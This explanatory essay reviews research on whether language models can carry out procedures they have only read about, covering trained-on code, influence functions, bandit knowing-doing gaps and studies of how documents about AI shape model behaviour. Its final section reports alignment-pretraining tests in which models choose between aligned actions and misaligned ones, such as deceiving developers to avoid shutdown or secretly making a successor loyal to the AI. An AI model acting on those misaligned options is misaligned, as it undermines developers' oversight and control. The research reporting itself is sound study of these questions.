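To find out whether a model can carry out a procedure after training on its description, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, used short computer programs. A program states a procedure exactly, and a researcher can run it to get the right answer for any input. A generator made up most of the programs, so the models could not have known them already. One is a function called Blaankle:

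```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

Blaankle doubles a number and removes any minus sign, so Blaankle of −7 is 14. A model with the code in its context only has to follow three lines. In a harder test, Cook and colleagues trained a model on the code of functions like this one, without any examples of inputs and their outputs, and then asked it for the output given only the function's name and a number.

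### What training on the code rewards

The experiment uses the ordinary next-token loss in two ways. Let c be the text that names the function, s its code, x an input and y the answer for that input, including any written steps. The vertical bar means "given":

declarative loss = −ln p(s | c)

execution loss = −ln p(y | c, x)

The declarative loss falls as the model gets better at writing the function's code on request, and the execution loss falls as it gets better at giving the function's output.

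If Blaankle is one of the functions without examples, training uses only its declarative loss. A model that recites the three lines with complete certainty has a declarative loss of zero, even if it gives "14" a probability of only 0.01 when asked for Blaankle of −7. Its execution loss on that question would be 4.61, but training never computes it. The reversal curse arises in a similar way, because the training formula omits the probability that the test depends on.

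The main experiments used 200 functions that turn one whole number into another through arithmetic, loops and conditions. For 100 of them, Cook and colleagues also provided 30 demonstrations per function, each a word problem with its solution. The other 100 appeared only as code. A program chose the request that came before the code at random from 20 wordings, and this variety was essential. Each stage of training went through its material five times.

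### Demonstrations before or after

Cook and colleagues tried two orders of training, which they call proactive and retroactive:

| Order | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code and demonstrations for 100 functions | Code alone for the other 100, including Blaankle |
| Retroactive | Code alone for all 200 functions | Demonstrations for 100 functions, not including Blaankle |

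In both orders, the model can learn from the demonstrated functions how code relates to results. It has to apply this to Blaankle without seeing it run.

Before training, the models got none of the answers right. Accuracy stayed negligible or low when they were trained only on the code of the undemonstrated functions, or only on the code and demonstrations of the others. After both stages of the proactive order, Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, gave the right output for the undemonstrated functions 37 per cent of the time. The outputs are whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so this is good evidence that the model had learned something about how to run the programs. It was still less reliable than when the code was in its context. The average doesn't show whether the model had mastered about a third of the functions or had an unreliable grasp of most of them.

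Cook and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes the effect of training on new code. In that stage, the model learns both the code and the results of functions, so weights that store code in a form the model can run lower the loss on both. After that, a change that makes Blaankle's code more probable can also make its outputs more probable. They measured only the models' answers, so this explanation remains untested.

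It also cannot fully account for the retroactive order, in which the model stores Blaankle's code before it trains on any demonstrations. The later training must instead make the stored code easier to use. The retroactive order worked much better with reinforcement learning than with imitation. In imitation, the model trained on worked solutions written by GPT-4o. At first it memorised the solutions for the demonstrated functions, and it got better at the others only after more examples. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem. Each solution scored 1 if its answer was correct, 0 if it was wrong and −1 if it gave no answer in the required format.

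Part of reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation seems to come from learning what to avoid. Cook and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model with DPO, a method that uses a fixed set of good and bad solutions. DPO did considerably better than imitation, though not as well as reinforcement learning. The remaining difference may arise because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, which would draw on whatever code the model had already stored.

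The retroactive order was less useful when the programs were familiar. Cook and colleagues repeated the experiment with problems from the programming practice website LeetCode, which were probably in the models' pretraining data. Accuracy was already high before fine-tuning. The proactive order still raised it the most, but the retroactive order did about as well as training on the demonstrations alone.

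### Reciting the steps and running them

A model that writes out its working may not need the whole procedure ready in its weights. Asked for Blaankle of −7, it could write that −7 plus −7 is −14, then that removing the minus sign gives 14. Each step takes little recall, and the result of one step is in the context for the next. In the biography experiments, writing down a person's birth month before classifying it helped for the same reason.

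Answers without written steps are therefore better evidence that the model can run a procedure from its weights. Models could sometimes answer this way, but less accurately than when they wrote the steps. The larger models were better at answering without them.

Cook and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine two programs. For example, they trained the model on the code of Zibble and Snurg separately, then defined the function Blorp as Zibble applied to the result of Snurg. Models could run some of these combinations when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, GPT-4o had some success and the smaller models failed. Balesni and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked models to combine two newly learned facts about invented couples.

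These tests only require a model to give a function's output. A model that has to choose an action may work out the right action but take a different one.

### What one description can replace

Developers would normally teach a model to run Blaankle by training it on examples of Blaankle's inputs and outputs. Cook and colleagues compared this with training on Blaankle's code. They first trained both models on demonstrations of other functions. After that, training on one piece of code worked about as well as training on up to 100 demonstrations, and sometimes better.

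The comparison leaves out the 3,000 demonstrations used in the first stage (100 functions with 30 each). If every later description saves 100 demonstrations, it takes about 30 new functions to make up for those 3,000. Matching 100 demonstrations does not mean that the model has learned a function well. If the average of 37 per cent applies here too, a model trained on 100 demonstrations would also have given the wrong answer most of the time.

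Bigger models needed fewer functions to learn how code relates to results. A Llama model with 8 billion weights trained on 100 functions did about as well on functions it had never seen demonstrated as a 1-billion-weight model trained on 800.

Descriptions have another advantage when the available examples are unrepresentative. A shift cipher, like the one in talkie's programming test, moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are much more common on the web than other shifts, because people often use them to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. A model trained on these examples could become good at shifting by 13 without learning to shift by 8.

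Cook and colleagues invented three variations on standard ciphers, called Alice, Bob and Kevin, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. They deliberately made some shifts far more common than others in the demonstrations. A model trained on these demonstrations did worse when the shift changed. They trained another model first on LeetCode programs with demonstrations, and then on the ciphers' code alone. Its accuracy varied less from one shift to another, because the shift in the code is a variable that can take any value.

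Training on both the cipher code and the uneven examples gave the best results. The code counteracted the bias in the examples, and the examples gave the model practice at carrying out the cipher. GPT-4o probably knew the standard ciphers already, so it may have needed to learn only how the new ones differed. That makes the test closer to updating a known procedure than to learning one from scratch.

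### Code, prose and grammar rules

Most recipes and manuals are in prose. Cook and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each function in English. In one sentence, it described the function Blaankle as doubling the input and then taking the absolute value.

Models learned to run the functions better from code than from prose descriptions, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest that prose may be ambiguous and long-winded, or that pretraining may have made models better at reasoning from code. The description of Blaankle is short and clear, so the second explanation seems more likely for functions this simple. A loop with several conditions would be harder to describe clearly in English.

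Descriptions other than code can also work. Cook and colleagues generated 200 artificial grammars, each a small set of formal rules for building sentences. The grammars might differ in whether the verb comes first or last, and whether adjectives come before or after their nouns. The model trained on the rules of all 200 but saw example sentences from only 100. It then had to write a sentence in one of the other 100 grammars using a given list of words, and a parser checked whether the sentence followed the rules.

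A model trained in only one of the two proactive stages did about as well as a program that strung words together at random. After both stages, it did far better, and it wrote its sentences without any intermediate steps. The retroactive order also worked, but less well.

In the Kalamang experiments, by contrast, Gemini gained little from the linguist Visser's explanations, even with the whole grammar book in its prompt. This may be because the artificial grammars are far simpler than Kalamang and their rules leave nothing to interpret. The model had also been trained to turn 100 sets of rules into sentences, whereas Gemini had not been trained to use Visser's explanations. Cook and colleagues did not test whether similar training would help a model use a real grammar book.

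### Which documents affect an answer

The experiments with invented programs show that fine-tuning can turn a description into an ability, but they don't show whether models acquire abilities from descriptions in ordinary pretraining. To investigate this, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started with two finished models and estimated which pretraining documents had made particular answers more probable.

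The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. That would take a separate training run for every document, so Ruis and colleagues used an estimate called an influence function. Leaving out its approximations, the calculation is:

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g lists how steeply the loss on that text changes with each weight. The influence is positive if the weight changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable. H describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives more importance to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, because a single document can move the trained weights further in those directions. A score of 1 means that the document raised the natural logarithm of the answer's probability by about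 1.

Ranking a whole corpus this way would take about as much computation for each question as pretraining did. Ruis and colleagues therefore sampled 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, from the training text of two of Cohere's Command R models, which had 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

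They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. They found it for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions but only two of its mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found it for 30 per cent of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure.

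The documents that mattered most for the mathematics questions tended to show how to solve the same kind of problem. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁) and an exam question that asks for the same formula. Such documents were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

If a model uses a document for its method, that document should help with the same kind of problem whatever the numbers are. Ruis and colleagues found that a document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on the others well, which was mostly not true of factual questions. To check whether similar wording explained this, they repeated the analysis with similarly worded questions that required no reasoning, and the pattern mostly disappeared. Some of the connection still came from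 the way the models laid out their steps.

Ruis and colleagues think missing documents are unlikely to explain the difference between facts and mathematics, though they do not claim to have ruled this out. If the models had memorised answers to mathematical problems from a few rare pages, a sample of 2.5 billion tokens might have left those pages out. But the sample did contain documents with steps that matched 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and these documents were not among the most influential.

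The rankings make influence functions look more reliable than they have been shown to be. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor results across several tasks and attributes earlier successes partly to the choice of cases. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by training small models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

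Ruis and colleagues checked the method by retraining, but only for fine-tuning. Removing the documents it ranked as most influential from a fine-tuning set reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. They also used the same method for factual and mathematical questions, so random errors alone would not produce the difference between them. However, a bias towards texts that resemble the answer could still make a page of slope calculations look more important than it was.

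### From small experiments to pretraining

Each study addresses some of the other's limitations. They are not entirely independent, since Laura Ruis and Tim Rocktäschel worked on both. Ruis and colleagues studied real pretraining text but could not separate descriptions from demonstrations. Many of the influential documents contained worked arithmetic with other numbers, so the models might have learned the method from those examples and gained little from the formulas. Cook and colleagues could rule this out for Blaankle because they controlled every example the model was given. Their result makes it more plausible that formulas or code contributed something to Command R's answers beyond what the worked examples did. The Command R study, in turn, suggests that the ability Cook and colleagues produced with invented functions also matters for problems people actually give to models.

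Neither study establishes how often a model learns a procedure from a description during pretraining. Cook and colleagues started with models that could already follow code in their context, so fine-tuning only had to link a name to code and make that code usable. They also repeated each program five times in a small training set. In pretraining, a description might appear once, followed by billions of tokens of other text, and most of what the model gained from it could fade.

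Pretraining also mixes descriptions and demonstrations in no particular order. Cook and colleagues imitated this by training a Llama model on all the material in a single stage. The model learned less than it did in the proactive order from the same number of copies of each program, but it nearly caught up when they repeated the code often enough. They think the model gained little from the early copies because it had not yet learned how code relates to results. If so, a description might be more useful late in pretraining than at the start.

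Developers could deliberately change the order of the training text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on abstract data generated by simple rules improved later training on language, code and mathematics. This suggests that early practice with rules can affect what a model learns from later text, though the experiment did not test whether a model can carry out a procedure it has only read about.

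A more direct test would be to insert descriptions of invented procedures into a pretraining run, as Chang and colleagues did with invented facts, and then ask the finished model to carry them out. Researchers could measure how much a description contributes by itself by varying the number of copies and adding demonstrations for only some procedures. The results would matter for safety as well as for teaching models useful skills. Cook and colleagues warn that instructions in training text could produce unintended behaviour, and descriptions of an AI's character can also change how a model behaves.

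## Models that work out the right move and make another

Cook and colleagues' models only had to give a program's output. An agent, a model that takes actions and sees their results, also has to choose what to do. In 2024, separate groups led by Davide Paglieri and Anian Ruoss tested models on simple games and found that a model could describe the consequences of a move and still play badly. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

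Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap between the move a model works out and the move it makes, using a task in which a simple rule gives the recommended choice at every step. They tested Gemma 2, Google's open models from 2024, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. These models are small by present standards, as the largest has about a sixtieth as many weights as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they came out before developers began training models to think at length.

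### Ten buttons and fifty presses

The task is a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The prompt tells the model that it is in a room with several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the model can discover only by pressing it. The model makes 50 presses, and before each one it gets a list of its earlier presses and their rewards. A player who always presses the button that has given the best rewards so far may never find a better one, but pressing poor buttons lowers the total reward.

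The Gemma models tried too few buttons. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the two larger models tried an average of 6.5 and the smallest tried four. They tried few new ones after the tenth press. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, is a standard way to balance trying new options against using good ones. The player gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

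score = average reward so far + √(c / number of presses of this button)

The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button. In the worked examples that Schmied and colleagues wrote, c is 1. In the usual version, c grows slowly with the total number of presses, so a neglected button eventually gets another try. A button that the player has never pressed has an unlimited bonus. Here is an invented example with three buttons and c set to 1:

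| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Red | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Blue | 0 | unknown | unlimited | unlimited |

The player should press blue next. If blue pays 0.05, its score becomes 1.05 and red has the highest score. Green has a higher average than red, but a single press is weak evidence of what red usually pays.

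### The right sum and the wrong button

Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-weight model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses. They counted a calculation as right if it put the same button first as the true scores did, so small arithmetic errors did not matter. By that standard, 87 per cent of the calculations were right. Even then, the model pressed the button with the highest score only 21 per cent of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time. (The paper's introduction puts this last figure at 64 per cent, which makes little difference.)

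In the example above, the model would work out that blue should come next and then press red. Once a player has tried every button, the best button overall is also the best one tried so far, and the researchers counted pressing it as correct. So each of these errors must have happened while at least one button was still untried. The experiment is good evidence that the model failed to try new options when it had worked out that it should, but weaker evidence about other kinds of choice.

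A model can sometimes do better by ignoring UCB. When the models played in their own way with 20 buttons, the two larger ones lost less reward over 50 presses than UCB did, because UCB spends its first 20 presses trying each button once. But in the test of the gap between working out the right move and making it, the model did not follow the prompt's instruction to act on the scores.

Next-token prediction may cause some bad choices. A name that has come up ten times in a passage is likely to come up again, so a model trained on text learns to repeat. Schmied and colleagues tested this by adding up to 100 repeats of one button press to the list of earlier presses. The smallest model chose the repeated button 96 per cent of the time, even though another button had given a higher reward. The largest did so 14 per cent of the time and mostly chose the button with the highest reward on the list,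 so copying cannot explain its failure to explore.

### What practice changed

The researchers then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and button presses, using the buttons' rewards as the score. After 30,000 updates, both models lost less reward than before. The share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the list contained up to ten repeats of a press, that model chose the repeated button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70 per cent.

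The model still explored too little. Rewarding it with an extra point for each new button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Written reasoning was also essential, because a model trained without it barely caught up with an untrained model that wrote its reasoning down.

Schmied and colleagues say that reinforcement learning narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the largest model but trained the other two. After training, they reported how much reward the models lost and how many buttons the models tried, but not how often a correct calculation led to the matching press. Training might have made the models better at following their reasoning or better at reasoning.

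The same method worked in noughts and crosses, where a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. Against an opponent that moved at random, the smallest model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing. The prompt listed the legal moves. Without that list, the model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent.

Two further results suggest that the models lacked little. When a program made the 27-billion-weight model, without fine-tuning, try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. The model could use this information but had not collected it on its own. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on 1.6 million choices made by a UCB program, using the ordinary next-token loss. That model played about as well as UCB, whether or not the examples included the written calculations. Text that demonstrates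 good choices can therefore teach a model to explore, although describing the rule was not enough.

### Skills that are missing, unused or unconnected

A model that names the right move and makes another may lack the skill to carry out the right one. It may have the skill but not use it, because nothing in the request calls for it. Or it may work out the right move and then choose on some other basis. Gemma's button presses are the clearest example of this third problem, since the model had just done the sum and only had to write the button's colour to press it. Newer tests of the gap include examples of the other two.

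In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) gave two small OpenAI models written questions about a market in which rival cafés choose where to open and what to charge, and customers weigh price against walking distance. Three questions required the model to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs, from what it could observe. Each model gave a total of 27 answers to these. GPT-5.2 graded each answer on whether it identified the right principle and, separately, on whether it applied that principle correctly.

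GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 29.6 per cent of its answers and never applied it correctly. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, identified it in 37.0 per cent and applied it correctly in 18.5 per cent. Singh also tried four other prompts, but GPT-4.1-mini applied the principle correctly only once in 135 answers. This looks like a missing skill, because a model could recognise that a rival's prices reveal its costs without being able to calculate those costs, which is much harder.

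One prompt told the models to state the principles, then make predictions, then decide. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 25.9 per cent on both measures, which Singh describes as closing the gap. However, it identified the principle less often than before, and Singh's table still lists a gap of 14.8 per cent. If that is the share of answers that identified the principle but misapplied it, then an equal share must have reached the right result without identifying the principle, and the model was still failing to use some of what it wrote.

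Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied a skill that models have but do not use. They collected science and mathematics questions that have no valid answer. In one, Jake holds 561 club cards from a deck that started with 543, and returns 111 of them. GPT-4 calculated that the deck then had 93. Asked whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake had more cards than the deck contained. The table shows how often each model noticed the flaw in 1,000 such questions:

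| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer and mention any problem | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |

The last column may overstate the models' ability, because every question was flawed and a model that always objected would score 100 per cent. Ahn and colleagues then trained Qwen on its own responses to two of the prompts, the plain request for an answer and the question about problems. Each response began with a marker for answering or checking, so the model learned to choose between them. After this training, it identified 67.8 per cent of the flaws when simply asked to answer, up from 10.8. Its accuracy on two ordinary tests fell by about a point or less, so it cannot have been objecting to most sound questions.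 Because the training responses came from Qwen itself, the improvement is strong evidence that the model already had much of the skill it needed.

### Looking for knowledge inside the model

The remaining studies examine a model's internal state for knowledge, instead of its written answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases. Doctors had judged that 144 of these involved a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The model flagged 65 of the hazards in its replies, or 45 per cent. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, which means it had a 98 per cent chance of scoring a random hazard higher than a random harmless case. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

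An AUROC and a share of hazards flagged are different measures, though Basu and colleagues treat the difference between the two figures as a gap of 53 percentage points. The 45 per cent is also too low, because it came from a program that searched the replies for urgent phrases and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the figure to 73 per cent.

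The classifier's task may have been easier than it looks. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were messages from real patients. A classifier that could only tell which source a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The real classifier also learned from the doctors' labels, so its success does not mean that the model had sorted the cases in the same way.

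The researchers then tried to make the model use the information. Their most successful method pushed its internal state towards the average state for hazards it had flagged. This corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had previously caught. The model may therefore have held information that barely affected its replies, but the size of the gap between what it held and what it used remains unclear.

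Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small maze. It had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate from its internal state where it took itself to be, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated:

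gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seemed to bring its moves closer to its beliefs and values without making its beliefs more precise. Its position was harder for the classifiers to identify after it had reasoned.

The inferred values are a weak point. They predicted the model's move only 29.2 per cent of the time before it reasoned and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. If the inferred values were wrong, the model would appear to act against its values even when it did not. Part of the fall in the gap could therefore come from better estimates after reasoning.

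Three individual failures are easier to interpret. In each, the model moved in a direction that it correctly reported, in a separate run, was blocked by a wall. It may therefore have had the information without using it when it chose the move. Okcu and colleagues present these failures as illustrations, so they do not indicate how often this happens.

### What people say and what works

Gemma had presumably learned the UCB rule from text and could write it out, but it had not learned from text to follow it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that learning from human text has limits of this kind. They claim, roughly, that text teaches a model what people say, and that the model learns what works from experience.

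Silver and Sutton point out that a model that imitates people also inherits their mistakes. If its training text ended 300 years ago, it might reason about physics in Newton's terms and need experiments to get further. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. For example, a person rating a cake recipe can only predict how the cake will turn out, but can report how it tastes after eating it.

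Schmied and colleagues' results support part of this. Practice improved the models' choices, and a model that learned by pressing buttons needed no examples from an expert. But a model that imitated the UCB program played about as well as UCB, so experience was not the only way to learn good choices. Silver and Sutton could reply that somebody had to discover UCB first, and that there is no reason to expect a model trained to imitate it to do better.

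Other researchers think that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities and that reinforcement learning mainly selects among them. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each mathematics or programming problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more with enough attempts.

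An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on A, but the model no longer uses the approach that occasionally solved B. Yue and colleagues concluded that the methods of the time made a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce but did not give it new ways to reason.

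Two replies dispute this. Wen, Liu and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025) object that a model with many attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in one popular mathematics competition, random guessing would find it within 1,000 attempts more often than not. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead on such problems even with many attempts. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the original models solved most of them with valid reasoning at least once.

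Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier training runs were too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model had never solved, however many attempts it made. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than select from what a model can already do, although the original model still supplied the language and knowledge. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system and one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, also built on human work. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker.

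For an agent, choosing the right action reliably can matter as much as gaining a new ability. A program can discard 199 wrong answers to a mathematics problem if it can recognise the right one, but an agent that deletes the wrong file may not get another attempt. Gemma's written calculation also contained the right button, so it needed to choose that button reliably.

Current agents can do long tasks despite lapses of this kind. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. An agent that ignored its own correct conclusions as often as Gemma did could hardly finish such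 a task, though an agent might make many such mistakes and correct them along the way. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the result is due to reinforcement learning rather than a larger model or better text.

### Whether the disconnect is permanent

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that more training cannot connect a chatbot's behaviour to its knowledge. By his definition, behaviour is based on knowledge only if different knowledge would have led to different behaviour. A chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. He thinks this happens because it learned the rules from descriptions of chess and its moves from records of games, and nothing in next-token prediction connects the two.

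Broersen supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose the training text consistently stated the wrong rules of chess but recorded games played by the right ones. A model trained on it would recite the wrong rules, play by the right ones, and show no sign of a problem. He concludes that in ordinary models, knowledge and behaviour agree only because they agree in the human texts the models learned from. More training makes them agree more closely, which hides the disconnect but doesn't remove it.

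The thought experiment establishes that next-token prediction does not guarantee a connection, but it leaves open whether such training can produce one. When the rules and the games in the training text agree, weights that use the rules to predict the moves can lower the loss on both. People can also have habits that contradict their rules. Many English speakers believe that a sentence should not end with a preposition, yet often end sentences that way. Broersen replies that people who notice such a contradiction will explain it or change something, whereas a chatbot apologises only because it has learned to.

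Cook and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence against the claim that the disconnect is permanent. Even when trained with next-token prediction alone, their model could sometimes run programs that had appeared in its training data only as code. Different code would have led to different answers, which meets Broersen's own test.

A model can also act on knowledge that it has written into its context. Okcu and colleagues transferred part of the model's reasoning from one decision to another, and the model's move followed the transferred reasoning. Broersen accepts that instructions in a prompt can guide behaviour but attributes this to a learned habit of obeying them. He may be right, but a model that writes down a rule and then follows it has still based its behaviour on the rule. Current models that think before they act can do this routinely.

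Broersen also argues that reinforcement learning from human ratings makes the disconnect worse, because the model then learns its behaviour from the raters and its knowledge from the training text. This concern is reasonable when the raters see only the final answer, but it applies less to training like Schmied and colleagues', in which the model writes its reasoning, acts, and is rewarded for the result. If correct reasoning helps only when the model follows it, this training encourages the model to do so.

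The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Broersen's claim. A model that can state a rule may not follow it, and training on text alone can leave stating a rule and following it unconnected. Broersen expects the problem to be worst in ethics, because ethical behaviour involves the most abstract patterns in text. If he were right that the two can never connect, a model trained on documents about how an AI should behave would learn to describe that behaviour but not adopt it.

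## Documents that describe how an AI behaves

Pretraining text includes many descriptions of AI systems, in news reports, research papers and science fiction. A model trained on a story in which an AI lies to prevent its own shutdown might learn only what happens in the story. But a chat model answers as an AI assistant, by predicting what that assistant would write next. If its predictions draw on such stories, the model could come to behave like the AIs in them.

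### A chatbot that answers in German

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a language model can behave as a document describes. Some of the same researchers named the reversal curse, which they noticed during this work. They invented seven chatbots with one habit each. Pangolin answers every question in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, but on no examples of their answers. They then named a chatbot, asked a question, and checked whether GPT-3 replied as that chatbot would, without writing out any reasoning first.

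GPT-3 gave the right kind of answer at most 6 per cent of the time when its training text repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times. The untrained model scored 2 per cent, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the automatic marking. With 300 paraphrases of each sentence, GPT-3 scored 17 per cent. Varied wording made facts recallable in the biography experiments, and here it also let a model act on a description. Acting on a description was still harder than recalling it. Even the smallest models learned to recall what a chatbot did, but they improved much less at doing it.

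GPT-3 could already write some German, so it only had to connect Pangolin's name with that ability. The prompt also named Pangolin, so the model was role-playing rather than changing its normal behaviour. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only an assistant made by Latent, an invented company, and a separate training document linked Latent with Pangolin. The best model in that test gave the right kind of answer 9 per cent of the time.

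Even a weak effect can matter if later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight Llama model that wrote film reviews, giving it up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 updates, a model trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88 per cent of the time. A model trained on the same text without those descriptions never found the larger reward. Reinforcement learning can reward an answer only if the model sometimes gives it, and the descriptions had made German answers likely enough to occur.

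### When descriptions and examples disagree

Descriptions of AI in pretraining text may conflict with the examples of good behaviour that a developer uses later. Meinke and Evans (2023) created a small conflict of this kind in *Tell, don't show*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on conversations in which it refused medical questions, such as how to treat an infected ear, but answered questions about broken objects. The training set also included statements, worded in 200 ways, that the model should answer questions about certain other body parts. If the hip was one of them, the conversations favoured refusing a question about it, while the statements favoured answering.

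Refusals in the examples began with "Sorry" and answers with "Sure", so Meinke and Evans measured how far the statements shifted the balance between those two words:

effect = ln[p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with the statements − ln[p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without them

The average effect was 0.58 in the direction of the statements, which multiplies the odds of "Sure" by about 1.8. A 1 per cent chance of answering would therefore rise to about 1.8 per cent, and the model would still have refused nearly every time. (Meinke and Evans give 3 per cent, which is more than a shift of 0.58 would produce.) The effect was statistically significant, and Meinke and Evans showed in a second task that matching keywords could not explain it. In that task, the influence of descriptions grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion weights.

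The examples had an advantage over the statements because only the examples had the same form as the test questions. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, no example contradicted the descriptions. Descriptions might therefore affect behaviour mainly in situations that the later examples do not cover.

### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

Researchers call an AI aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it works against them, for example by deceiving them to avoid a shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two trained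 on ordinary web text plus machine-written documents, which were about aligned AI for one model and misaligned AI for the other. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total and included research papers, news articles, science fiction and summaries of film plots.

The test was a set of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had language models write an average of about 2,800 documents each in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes the aligned action and explains why it rejected the other. They wrote a similar number in which the AI makes the opposite choice. They wrote no documents for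 the remaining questions, which came from textbook chapters. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

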